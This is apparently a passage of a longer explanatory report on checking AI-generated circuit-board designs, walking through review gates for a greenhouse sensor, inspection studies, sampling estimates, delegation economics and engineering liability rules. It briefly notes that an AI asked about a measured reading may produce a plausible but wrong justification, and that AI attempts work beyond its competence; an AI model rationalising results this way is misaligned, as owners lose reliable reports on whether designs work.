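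When a reviewing model lists no errors, the owner has nothing to check. Suppose 10% of designs are faulty, and a reviewer misses 30% of the faulty ones but never raises a false alarm. A design that passes still has a 3.2% chance of being faulty. If a second, independent reviewer also finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.0%. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the faulty designs the first one missed, the chance falls only to 2.6%.

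## What review workflow lets fewer errors through?

Every check misses something, so a good workflow combines checks that look for different faults and runs each one while those faults are still easy to fix. Suppose someone with no training in electronics wants an AI system to design the board for a greenhouse sensor. The sensor will run on three AA batteries, measure temperature and humidity every ten minutes, and send the readings by radio to a receiver in the house.

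The design goes through eight *gates*, points where work stops until somebody completes a check. In the table, "engineer" means someone the owner hires, or a friend who designs boards.

| Gate | What the owner can do | What needs an engineer | Evidence the AI must supply | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Answer open questions, agree on a test for each requirement | Spotting needs that nobody has mentioned | Its assumptions, open questions and proposed tests | Misread or missing requirements |
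| Block diagram | Add up the currents and compare them with the battery | Judging the power supply and radio | Voltage and current for every connection, awake and asleep | Incompatible parts, weak supplies, short battery life |
| Parts | Compare part numbers and limits with datasheets | Unclear datasheets | Exact part numbers, and a datasheet page for every figure | Invented parts, wrong variants, parts outside their limits |
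| Schematic | Run ERC and question every exclusion | The review itself | A calculation or datasheet page for every value and connection | Wrong pins and values, missing support components |
| Layout | Run DRC, lay real parts on a full-size printout | Reviewing the antenna, heat and ground copper | The manufacturer's limits, a 3D model, a list of critical tracks | Parts that don't fit, poor radio range, overheating |
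| Prototype run | Order a few boards from the reviewed files | Usually nothing | Parts list and assembly drawing | Rotated or substituted parts |
| First power-on | Follow a written sequence | Any reading outside the predicted range | Predicted voltage and current for each step | Short circuits, wrong supply voltages |
| Tests in use | Run the tests agreed at the start | Diagnosing failures | Step-by-step test instructions | Short battery life, poor range, damage from damp |

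*Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook on designing computer hardware with AI, recommends demanding stronger evidence as decisions become harder to undo. Each check must also be able to reject the design and be independent of whatever produced it. The greenhouse sensor's block diagram is easy to redraw, so a rough check is enough at first. Ordering boards costs money and takes weeks, so the two engineering reviews come before it.

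Much of this sequence is advice from engineers and toolmakers. The measured evidence comes mostly from software, where researchers have counted the errors that reviews find.

### Agreeing on what the board must do

All the later gates compare the design with the requirements, so a mistake in the requirements can pass every one of them. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, an account of AI coding at the software company Salesforce, describes a hypothetical agent that misinterprets an ambiguous requirement at the start. Everything it does afterwards is consistent with that interpretation. Its tests pass because they check the code against the same interpretation, and a reviewer approves the code. Pandey also describes a real project in which asking a person a question may have prevented this kind of error.

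The team was using AI agents to build a mobile-app designer and required a written specification before any code. The specification had to list assumptions, unresolved questions and ways the feature could fail. At first, the agents sent almost every question to an engineer. Most were *lookups*, such as whether a component already existed, which the agents could answer from the existing code. The others required *judgment* because no file contained the answer.

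For one feature, a person had to decide only whether the program should clear a property's whole value or keep any fixed text in it when a user disconnects the property from its data source. The team chose to clear the whole value. That contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and the tests before any agent wrote the code. If nobody had asked, the agents might have built and tested the feature on the wrong assumption, and all 4,500-plus tests could still have passed.

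Pandey doesn't report how many errors later reached users, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

The same distinction applies to the greenhouse sensor. A regulator's reference voltage is a lookup. Whether the sensor should store its readings while the receiver is switched off is a judgment, and only the owner can make it. This gate therefore suits a beginner better than the later ones do. The AI lists its assumptions and questions, the owner answers the ones about what the device is for, and together they turn each wish into a test with a number in it:

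| What the owner wants | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| It lasts a year | Average current stays below 0.2 mA, and the board still works when the supply falls to 3 volts |
| It is accurate | Readings are within 0.5°C of a good thermometer at 5, 20 and 40°C |
| It reaches the house | At least 990 of 1,000 reports arrive, with the sensor in its case and in its final position |
| It survives the greenhouse | It runs for two weeks in a closed box with a wet towel |
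| It doesn't lose data | After a day with the receiver off, all 144 missing readings arrive |

The current limit comes from the batteries. If they hold about 2,000 milliamp-hours, they can supply an average of 0.23 milliamps for a year (8,760 hours), which the owner rounds down to leave a margin. The test uses 3 volts because three nearly empty AA batteries together provide about that much.

An owner might never mention damp, and the AI might not ask. An hour with an engineer who has built outdoor devices could be more useful at this stage than later. Inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) give some support for starting review early. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) examined 203 inspections from five software projects. According to its fitted curve, reviewers found about 1.7 defects per page in requirements documents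 and 0.3 per page in code. A page of requirements may contain more decisions than a page of code, so the figures don't prove that requirements are worse, but they do show that reviewers can find many errors before anyone builds anything.

Errors caught early also took less time to fix. At JPL, correcting a defect took half an hour on average during an inspection, while a recent project had needed 5 to 17 hours per defect during formal testing. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* lists similar comparisons from other organisations, where fixing a defect in testing cost 6 to 20 times as much. Some of the difference may be because the defects that survive until testing are the difficult ones.

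### Checking the block diagram and the parts

The block diagram shows the batteries feeding a regulator, which feeds a microcontroller, a sensor and a radio. The AI labels each connection with its voltage and current when the board is awake and when it sleeps between readings.

This is already enough to catch one expensive mistake. Some popular regulators draw about 5 milliamps even when the rest of the board is asleep. At that rate, the batteries last 2,000 mAh ÷ 5 mA = 400 hours, or 17 days. An electrical rules check (ERC) would not flag this, but the owner can find it by adding up the currents.

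Software can also help at this stage. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification for Early-Stage, Pre-Schematic Embedded System Design* (2026) describes DEVICES, a system meant to find incompatible devices before engineers spend time on a detailed schematic. Its only inputs are the datasheets and a high-level description of what connects to what. It represents the design as a network of devices that share power, data and an environment, and tests whether they are compatible.

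Next, the AI names the exact parts. The owner downloads each datasheet from the manufacturer, confirms that it covers the full part number, and compares the AI's figures with the pages it cites. The page numbers matter because, as Dumont and colleagues point out, a moderately complex board can have hundreds of components, and a single datasheet can exceed 100 pages.

This comparison finds wrong figures but not missing ones. If the AI never mentions the regulator's own current, the owner has nothing to compare. Starting from the datasheet and asking the AI to account for every row in the datasheet's tables of limits and electrical characteristics partly solves this. The regulator's current will be in one of those rows, so the AI has to explain what it means for this board.

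### Reviewing the schematic and the layout

At the schematic gate, the owner runs ERC and asks the AI to explain each remaining warning and exclusion. An AI reviewer can then look for further faults. After that, the owner needs an engineer to notice what is missing.

Applied EE's *Early Design Reviews* says a reviewer doesn't have to be a better engineer than the designer, just a different one, because the designer tends to see what they intended to draw. This suggests that a junior engineer could be a useful reviewer, though not a friend who can't read a schematic. Applied EE also provides a self-review checklist with a few questions a beginner can answer, such as whether every chip's power pin connects to the right supply.

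The engineer should receive the requirements and acceptance tests along with the schematic, the parts list, the datasheets and the AI's calculations. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment in which AI reviewers without a specification examined short programs that each contained one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs of one experiment, the reviewer complained about a different assumption and declared the function correct. Each set had only five programs and the reviewers were AI models, but a human engineer needs a specification too.

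It helps if the engineer forms an opinion before reading the AI's explanations. In the Salesforce workflow, the reviewing agents first worked separately so that they wouldn't anchor on each other's findings. The owner can also name specific worries, such as battery life and the antenna, and ask for a list of everything the engineer checked, including the parts that were fine. Without that list, the owner can't tell whether a lack of comments on the radio means that it is correct or that the engineer ran out of time. Altium's *Schematic Design Review Checklist* says that reviews often miss many problems because companies are too pressed for time, and that these problems then surface in prototype tests.

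The layout gets a separate review. JAK Services' *PCB Design Rules* lists engineering checks that go beyond ERC and DRC, including return paths, heat, electrical noise and protection from static electricity. Most of them need an engineer, but the owner can do the mechanical ones. Harris, writing for Altium, recommends checking that screws and washers have enough room and that a 3D model of the board fits its case. A beginner can also print the layout at full size and place the real parts on the paper. This would probably have caught the battery-holder mistakes on the light-up earring.

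Each review applies only to the version that the engineer saw. AllSpice's *design review checklist template* recommends reviews after the schematic, after the layout and before release, each tied to an exact version of the design. A new version from the AI may change something the engineer has already approved, so the owner can have software list the differences and send the engineer anything unexpected.

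Pandey describes a useful rule for disagreements, under which an AI judge could downgrade a passing result but could not upgrade a failing one, however persuasive the argument. For the greenhouse board, this means any objection the engineer raises to the antenna stands until the engineer withdraws it or a measurement settles it, even if the AI explains why the antenna is fine.

### Turning the board on in stages

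The owner orders five boards but turns on only one until it has passed testing, so a serious fault can destroy just that board.

The power comes from a bench supply (an adjustable source with a current limit) instead of the batteries. Three AA batteries can push several amps through a short circuit, enough to burn a component. At 4.5 volts and a limit of 50 milliamps, a bench supply can deliver at most 0.23 watts, so most faults will warm the board a little without damaging it.

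A current limit doesn't protect a chip from excessive voltage, though. For that, the layout needs a removable link between the regulator and everything it feeds, and the owner has to ask for this link at the schematic stage. The sequence is then:

1. With the power off, measure the resistance between the supply and ground. A reading of a few ohms suggests a short circuit.
2. Leave the link open, apply power and measure the regulator's output. It should be close to 3.3 volts.
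3. Turn the power off, close the link, apply power again and compare the current with the prediction.
4. Load a small test program, then switch on the sensor and the radio one at a time. The radio may need a higher current limit.
5. Put the board to sleep and measure the current again.

The second step would catch a regulator with the wrong feedback resistor before it could destroy the microcontroller. It would also reveal the regulator that uses 5 milliamps, since nothing else would be drawing current.

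The AI has to write down the expected readings, with an acceptable range for each, before the owner measures anything. If the owner measures 5 milliamps first and then asks whether that is normal, the AI may produce a plausible reason why it is. When a reading falls outside its range, the owner turns the power off and gets help instead of continuing.

A beginner can follow this sequence on a board powered by AA batteries. A device that plugs into the mains needs a qualified person at this stage, because a mistake could kill someone.

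### Testing the board in use

A board that has passed its first power-on still has to pass the acceptance tests. Some take only minutes. In one, the owner lowers the bench supply from 4.5 volts to 3 volts, to imitate batteries running down over a year, and checks whether the reports continue. But collecting 1,000 reports takes about a week at six an hour.

These tests should use the finished case and the final location, because the case and wet plants can weaken the radio signal. If a test fails, the owner knows which requirement the board missed, but may need the engineer to find the cause.

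The owner shouldn't relax a test to fit the result. If only 940 of the 1,000 reports arrive, 94% may be good enough, since a greenhouse rarely needs every reading, but accepting it changes the requirements. The owner should record that change and ask whether the missing reports could all come from the coldest nights.

Testing five prototypes will probably not reveal failures that take years to develop or that affect one unit in fifty, so an owner who wants to sell the sensor has to test more units and track returns.

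### How many errors inspections find

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an early procedure for organised inspection by a team of about four people. Each member first studies the material alone. One member then paraphrases every piece of logic for the others while the team looks for errors, leaving the fixes until later. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan later wrote that starting his career in hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the parts, had shaped his thinking about the cost of correcting mistakes.

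In one of his examples, a program for the insurance company Aetna, inspections found 82% of the known errors. Tests of the individual modules found the other 18%, and no more appeared during acceptance testing or six months of use. This was only one program, and the true detection rate may have been lower because the total excludes errors that nobody noticed. But about half of the errors the inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions, which automatic checks on a schematic tend to miss.

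People working alone find fewer defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. When developers reviewed 200 lines an hour or less, design reviews caught nearly two thirds of the defects and code reviews caught more than half. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method of self-review, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design.

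Everyday code review is usually much less formal and can miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. It also cites a Microsoft finding that only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects.

*Applying the Code Inspection Process to Hardware Descriptions* (Gilray, 1996) reports on about a year of inspecting chip code at Hewlett-Packard. The engineers found relatively few major defects, probably because they had already simulated the code and converted it into gates. They thought the main benefit was that designers learned good practices from one another. Gilray expected inspections of specifications to find more. This suggests spending engineers' time where automatic checks are weakest. For the greenhouse board, that means reviewing the requirements,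 the supporting components and the antenna rather than checking again for unconnected pins.

*Design Inspections and Software Product Metrics in an Embedded Systems Design Course* (Bruce, 2004) describes a course in which students inspected both hardware and software before building a prototype. Earlier teams, facing a 16-week deadline, had skipped proper reviews and relied on repeated testing and fixing. Bruce reports that students and outside reviewers received the new process well, but their approval is weaker evidence than a count of the faults it prevented.

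### How much to review at once

Reviewers are often advised to review small amounts of work slowly. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, and no more than 400, at less than 500 lines an hour. The case study found fewer defects per line as reviews grew. Kelly and colleagues saw the same pattern at JPL, where moderators tried to cover no more than 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. Long documents may contain more routine material with fewer defects, so neither result proves that reviewers got worse at finding them.

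Later NASA data only partly support these limits. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) draws on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects, though many of the records were incomplete.

| Inspections | Average defects found within the guideline | Average defects found outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended reading pace, all years | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| Recommended reading pace, 1995 and later | 4.4 | 4.1 |
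| Meetings limited to two hours, all years | 7.1 | 23.6 |

Keeping to the reading pace made a large difference in the older inspections but no significant difference in the newer ones, only 23 of which had kept to it. Reviewers found more defects in meetings longer than two hours, but they found more per hour of effort in shorter meetings.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the largest recent study, examined 330,343 proposed multi-file changes to open-source software. Each additional file reduced the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce those odds by about 60%. However, files were least likely to need a later bug fix when the change involved around ten files rather than fewer, perhaps because reviewers of very small changes lacked context.

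File order also mattered a little. In changes that listed files alphabetically, 56.7% of first files later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of thirtieth files. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. An owner could therefore divide the greenhouse design into power, sensor and radio sections, put the riskiest first, and include the block diagram with each so that the engineer keeps the context.

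### Whether checklists help

The most common advice for hardware review is to use a checklist, but experiments with checklists in software review have had mixed results. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review code that contained two security flaws. Those told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the flaws than those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code.

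*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) likewise found no significant difference between reviewers with and without a checklist, in either defects found or false alarms. It also describes an earlier experiment on requirements documents in which checklists did no better than unguided reading, but reviewers given specific scenarios found more faults. However, Braz and colleagues mention a study in which a checklist helped undergraduates find more issues and halved their false alarms.

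A focused question may be more useful to an expert than a long checklist. Asking "What could drain this battery in a month?" directs attention to a particular failure, which a hundred boxes to tick may not do. But beginners don't know what could drain a battery. A checklist gives them questions they wouldn't have thought of, though they may still be unable to answer them.

### What happens when people review AI-written work

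A review step doesn't guarantee human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes to fairly popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the reviewed changes, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. A person therefore helped review about 16% of all the changes.

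AI authorship isn't the only reason for this low figure. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, a person helped review about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the others. But about a quarter of human reviewers' comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. The rest included brief approvals and detailed criticism.

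Duma and colleagues did not measure how many bugs got through, but their results still give reason not to count comments or approvals as evidence of checking. In a larger sample, Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to appear in a later bug fix. The reviewers may have commented most on the files that were hardest to get right.

For the greenhouse board, a more useful record would list each requirement, the evidence that the design meets it and the person or tool that checked the evidence. Salesforce's team used a table like this to link every success criterion to code and a test. An empty row shows the owner which requirement nobody has checked. Electronic Specifier recommends similar records for AI-generated schematics, including their assumptions, open issues and main risks.

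### Estimating how many errors remain

The simplest way to measure a workflow is to check a random sample of what it has approved. Lijo's limit for a run without errors has a simple approximation. It comes from setting the chance of a clean sample of $n$ independent items, when a share $p$ of the work is wrong, to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a review of 30 items finds no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. If a review of 300 finds none, the limit is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives these limits, but this shortcut gives a limit that is too high for very small samples. For five prototypes with no errors, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

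The formula is more useful for judging a workflow than a single board. Suppose the greenhouse board has 300 connections, and an engineer checks 30 at random and finds no mistakes. More than twenty of the others could still be wrong, and any one of them might stop the board from working. If this particular board has to work, the engineer should check every connection. Sampling makes more sense for a company that produces hundreds of designs and wants to know how many faulty ones its checks miss.

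The items must be a random sample of the work, not chosen by the AI, and the checker must recognise every error. If the checker finds only a share $d$ of the errors, the limit rises to about $3/(nd)$. A clean sample of 30 then allows an error rate of up to 20% if the checker finds half of the errors. If the checker can't recognise any errors, a clean sample of any size puts no limit on the error rate.

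*PCBSchemaGen* (2026) tested an automatic checker against a careful human review of 300 AI-generated schematics. A circuit-board designer with more than ten years of experience judged each schematic without knowing which model had produced it or whether the checker had passed it. The designer and the checker agreed on most of them. About half of the sample came from designs that the checker had rejected. That mix is good for testing a checker, but it overrepresents rejected designs, so the share of bad designs in the sample is not the AI's error rate.

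Another method is to plant errors. Someone adds 20 known faults to a copy of the design and gives it to a reviewer, who finds 14 of them and also reports 7 real errors. The reviewer has found 70% of the planted faults. If the same rate applies to real ones, the design contained

$$\frac{7}{14/20} = 10$$

real errors, of which about 3 remain.

That estimate is rough. With only 20 planted faults, the reviewer's true detection rate could reasonably be between about 48% and 85%, which would leave between one and eight real errors in the design. The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, but people tend to plant obvious mistakes, such as a missing wire. If the reviewer finds only 35% of the real errors, for example, the design had 20 of them and 13 remain.

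Planted faults can also measure a whole workflow. The owner adds them at the start and records which gate catches each one. The results might show that the schematic review finds wrong resistor values but never a missing capacitor. The faults must stay in a separate copy of the design, or one could be manufactured.

A beginner can't do this alone. An AI system could plant the faults, but somebody has to confirm that each one is a fault and that the seven other findings are real errors. One engineer could plant the faults and judge the findings while another does the review. For a single greenhouse sensor, that would cost far more than another set of boards. A company that orders a new AI-designed board every week could spread the cost over all its boards.

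## When is it reasonable to delegate work one cannot check, and who answers for it?

Someone who can't check a design can still sensibly order it if a mistake would be cheap enough. Suppose a right design is worth $B$ to the owner after all costs, a wrong one loses $C$, and the AI gets a share $p$ of designs wrong. If the alternative is to build nothing, unchecked delegation pays on average when

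$$(1-p)B > pC \quad\text{or}\quad C < \frac{1-p}{p}\,B$$

For delegation to be reasonable, the loss from an error has to be less than nine times the benefit of correct work if the error rate is 10%, and less than the benefit if the error rate is 50%.

The forum participant paid $178 for five assembled boards. If working boards are worth $200 more than they cost, ordering them unchecked pays as long as the error rate is below 200/378, or 53%, so the participant doesn't need to know whether the AI is right 90% of the time or only 60%.

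### When a check is worth its cost

A check that costs $k$ and catches a share $d$ of errors saves $pdC$ on average, if a caught error is cheap to fix. It is worth buying when

$$k < p\,d\,C$$

For a check that catches 70% of errors, the limits are:

| | $178 hobby order | $50,000 production run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of designs are wrong | $12 | $3,500 |
| 2% of designs are wrong | $2 | $700 |

A hobbyist risking twelve dollars on boards can't justify paying for an engineer's time, so they should run the free checks and place the order. The owner of a production run can afford to pay an engineer for days of work.

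The cost of fixes and false alarms lowers these limits. Suppose each error caught in the production design costs $2,000 to fix, and the check also flags 20% of good designs, at $1,000 each. The check is then worth up to 0.07 × $48,000 − 0.18 × $1,000, or $3,180.

A second check is worth less than the first. If the first check raises no false alarms, a design that passes it still has a 3.2% chance of being wrong. An independent second check that catches 70% of errors is worth about $1,130, but one that catches only 20% of the errors the first check missed is worth about $320.

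Building a few boards is also a check. A $178 set of prototypes before a $50,000 run pays for itself if it reveals more than about 4% of the possible faults.

Predictable Designs likewise advises using AI where mistakes are cheap and experienced engineers where they are expensive. The company sells help with product development, so it benefits if inventors are cautious. But it names costs that a beginner could easily leave out of $C$, such as a failed certification test or a part that nobody can supply in production quantities.

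### Where the rule fails

The rule compares the owner's gains with the owner's losses, so it leaves out harm to other people. Someone who builds a lithium battery charger might save $100 and create a small risk of burning down a neighbour's flat. The neighbour gets none of the savings and hasn't agreed to the risk. A qualified person should review a device like that, even if the owner's expected gain is positive.

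Often, nobody knows $p$. Suppose the production run would earn $20,000 if the design is right and lose $50,000 if it is wrong. Unchecked delegation then pays if the error rate is below 29%, and published error rates fall both above and below that figure. By the rule for runs without errors, the owner would need nine good designs in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 29%.

Losses that appear late are easy to underestimate. If a company sells a thousand sensors before the first one fails in the heat, it may owe refunds and shipping on top of the $50,000. By then it has counted the design as a success and may have trusted the same AI with the next one.

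The rule is also based on averages, so an owner who would go bankrupt after losing $50,000 should pay more for a check than the formula gives.

### When someone else bears the loss

The person who decides whether to check the work may not be the one who bears the consequences of mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs success against effort, and the employer gives success more weight than the worker does.

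In their main example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units of effort, their default values give these payoffs:

| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and is good at checking | 4.0 | 8.5 |

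In a model of delegation, a worker who is bad at checking gains by delegating everything and checking nothing, while the employer loses. This happens without laziness or automation bias, because checks that rarely find anything aren't worth the worker's effort. Near the threshold where the worker's best choice changes, a tiny difference in checking ability can switch the worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every one. The model's payoffs are illustrative, so they don't show how common this is.

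In this model, a worker who catches an error has to redo the task personally, so catching errors would be worthless to someone who can't do the task at all. A beginner with a circuit board is better off because they can cancel the order.

Companies can have the same incentive as the worker. If a company pays only a tenth of the damage its faulty products cause, the most it can gain from checking the production design falls from $3,500 to $350. Catalini and colleagues argue that strict liability and compulsory insurance would correct this by making companies pay for more of the harm.

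### How relying on AI differs from relying on an expert

People have always relied on experts whose work they can't check. Few people who cross a bridge could judge its design, but it is reasonable for them to cross it. Relying on work one can't check can be reasonable if there is some other basis for trusting it.

| Support for trust | Human engineer | AI-generated design |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A state board can take it away | None, unless a licensed engineer takes charge of the design |
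| Reputation | Former clients can describe the engineer's work | Benchmarks and users describe the model's work in general |
| Liability | A client can sue for negligence | Depends on the AI company's terms, which commonly disclaim accuracy |
| Independent certification | A laboratory tests the product | A laboratory tests the product in the same way |

The difference is smaller for electronics than for bridges. Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so many people who design consumer devices have no licence. Customers rely mainly on the manufacturer's liability and on product tests. An AI-designed board can go through the same tests, but a radio-emissions test won't show that the battery lasts 17 days.

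Engineers are also supposed to turn down work they aren't competent to do, whereas an AI system will often attempt work beyond its competence. One engineer's misunderstanding affects that engineer's clients, but a popular model can repeat a mistake on thousands of unrelated boards.

Human accountability has weaknesses too. In Process Industry Informer, Moran describes senior engineers who signed off calculations they had clearly not examined. He has also worked on legal cases in which engineers relied too heavily on simulation software and were judged incompetent. Those judgments came too late to prevent the harm, but they give other engineers a reason to check. An AI model can't lose a licence or a career, so the company that supplies it or the person who uses it has to be held accountable.

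### Responsible charge

Under US engineering law, a licensed engineer who seals a design must have been in *responsible charge* of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active involvement from conception to completion. An engineer who only reviews the finished drawings doesn't qualify.

The society's ethics board applied this definition to AI in NSPE Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the newsletter PE Matters (2025) listed among five new rulings in September 2025. The case concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired.

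The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board ruled that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without having kept responsible charge. It found that the engineer had reviewed the report adequately but had put the client's private information into a public AI tool without permission and left out technical citations.

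The ruling is less clear about disclosure. Its discussion says that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but its conclusion finds no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

An earlier case, from 1998, is closer to the beginner's situation. The board considered a CD-ROM whose advertisement told engineers they could design a highway by pointing and clicking, even if they had never designed one. It found that an engineer with no experience in highway design could not ethically use the disc to start offering that service.

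These are ethics rulings, while state boards enforce the licensing laws. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) permits AI as a tool but holds licensees responsible for everything they sign and seal. It also says they should not use AI on a project unless they are already competent to do the work. The board decided its existing rules were adequate and didn't write new ones.

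NSPE (2023), a position statement from a professional body, proposes extending responsibility further. It says that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure. The proposal is not legally binding.

When work requires a seal, these rules mean that an engineer has to take part from the start, so a beginner can't finish a design with AI and then pay an engineer to approve it. A hobby board needs no seal, so an engineer can review it at any stage, but the review is advice, and the owner remains responsible for the decision to build.

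The owner takes on more responsibility by selling the device. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets people claim for injury or property damage without proving negligence, and it counts software as a product. Someone who sells an AI-designed charger under their own name is its manufacturer, and can't defeat a claim just by showing that an AI chose the faulty part. The directive doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself, so it wouldn't compensate the owner for a useless batch of boards.

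### How safety standards treat design tools

Functional-safety standards, which cover systems whose failure could hurt people, have long dealt with design software that might be wrong. Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, developers assess whether a malfunction in each tool could introduce an error into a safety-related design or fail to detect one. If it could, they assess how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the error.

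The company has to *qualify* the tool unless the process is very likely to catch the tool's errors. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. The evidence can come from systematic tests, a record of past use, or an assessment of how the developer built the tool. The standard for aircraft electronics, DO-254, similarly lets a company skip qualification if it independently assesses the tool's output.

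An AI model that designs circuits would be hard to qualify. It accepts almost any request, may answer the same request differently each time, and can change when its developer updates it. A company would probably find it easier to leave the model unqualified and show that later checks catch its errors. If one of those checks is an AI reviewer, the company would have to either qualify the reviewer or show that later checks catch the errors it misses.

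A beginner can use this approach without following the standard. The owner has to establish that the checks are good, which usually requires an engineer, but doesn't have to establish how good the AI that produced the design is.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues extend the problem to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes production cheap, the ability to verify the results will limit how much useful work gets done. Murray summarises the argument for MIT Sloan in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, but the original paper is clearer about what the argument depends on.

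The paper gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A program that fails to compile has a $t$ of less than a second. For a sensor that has to survive ten summers, it may be ten years. The long wait is expensive even if the review itself takes an hour, because somebody has to answer for the result until then.

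The two costs divide work into four groups:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | Companies are tempted to use AI without adequate checks |
| Expensive to automate | People do the work | People do work that is hard for anyone to judge |

As AI improves, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, but they don't automatically become easier to verify.

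Using more experienced engineers may not make checking cheaper. If an engineer with four times the experience checks a design in a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, the check costs twice as much. The supply of experts may also shrink, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that AI takes over. The paper cites a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The finding fits this argument, but it doesn't show that these occupations will later lack people who can check the work.

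Several of the paper's conclusions follow from its assumptions. It assumes that human time is fixed and that experience comes only from work or simulated practice. Its core model takes wages and companies' verification budgets as given. The model also assumes that using AI to check AI greatly increases undetected problems, because the two share blind spots. Experiments have found such shared errors, but they have also found that a second AI model catches some of the first one's mistakes, so the size of the increase matters, and the paper doesn't measure it.

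The model's definition of verification matters even more, because a check, such as a unit test, counts as production once a machine can perform it reliably. An electrical rules check would therefore not count as verification. The claim that verification depends on people is then partly true by definition, and it leaves open how much of this human work will remain.

The best reply to the paper is that machines are rapidly taking over checks that used to need experts, as Anthropic's formal proofs for software libraries show. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code, because people make mistakes too. If this continues, the cost of checking could fall along with the cost of production.

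The paper accepts that some results are much easier to check than to produce, and it recommends better monitoring tools and simulated practice for future experts. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls software special because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. He expects measurement to spread to other knowledge work, including legal due diligence and parts of scientific research.

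For hardware, the reply is only partly convincing. Software can check a regulator's resistor values against a datasheet in seconds, and a proof can cover every input to a small digital circuit. But somebody still has to decide what the device must do, and seeing how a board holds up over ten summers still takes ten years, even if an AI designed it. Accelerated tests in a hot, damp chamber can shorten the wait, but they may miss failures that only slow ageing causes.

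The way a design is presented also affects how long it takes to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument only once, but if it is badly organised, every reader who checks it has to reconstruct it. The same is true of a published circuit. If the AI spends an extra minute linking each value to a datasheet page and this saves each of 50 builders an hour, it saves 50 hours in total.

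Companies can also plan how to check AI's work before they buy more AI. Buying AI licences without adding capacity to verify the results is like installing faster machines at the start of a production line and leaving inspection unchanged, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). The paper predicts that companies will automate low-risk checks and reserve people's attention for high-risk ones, rather than hire reviewers without limit.

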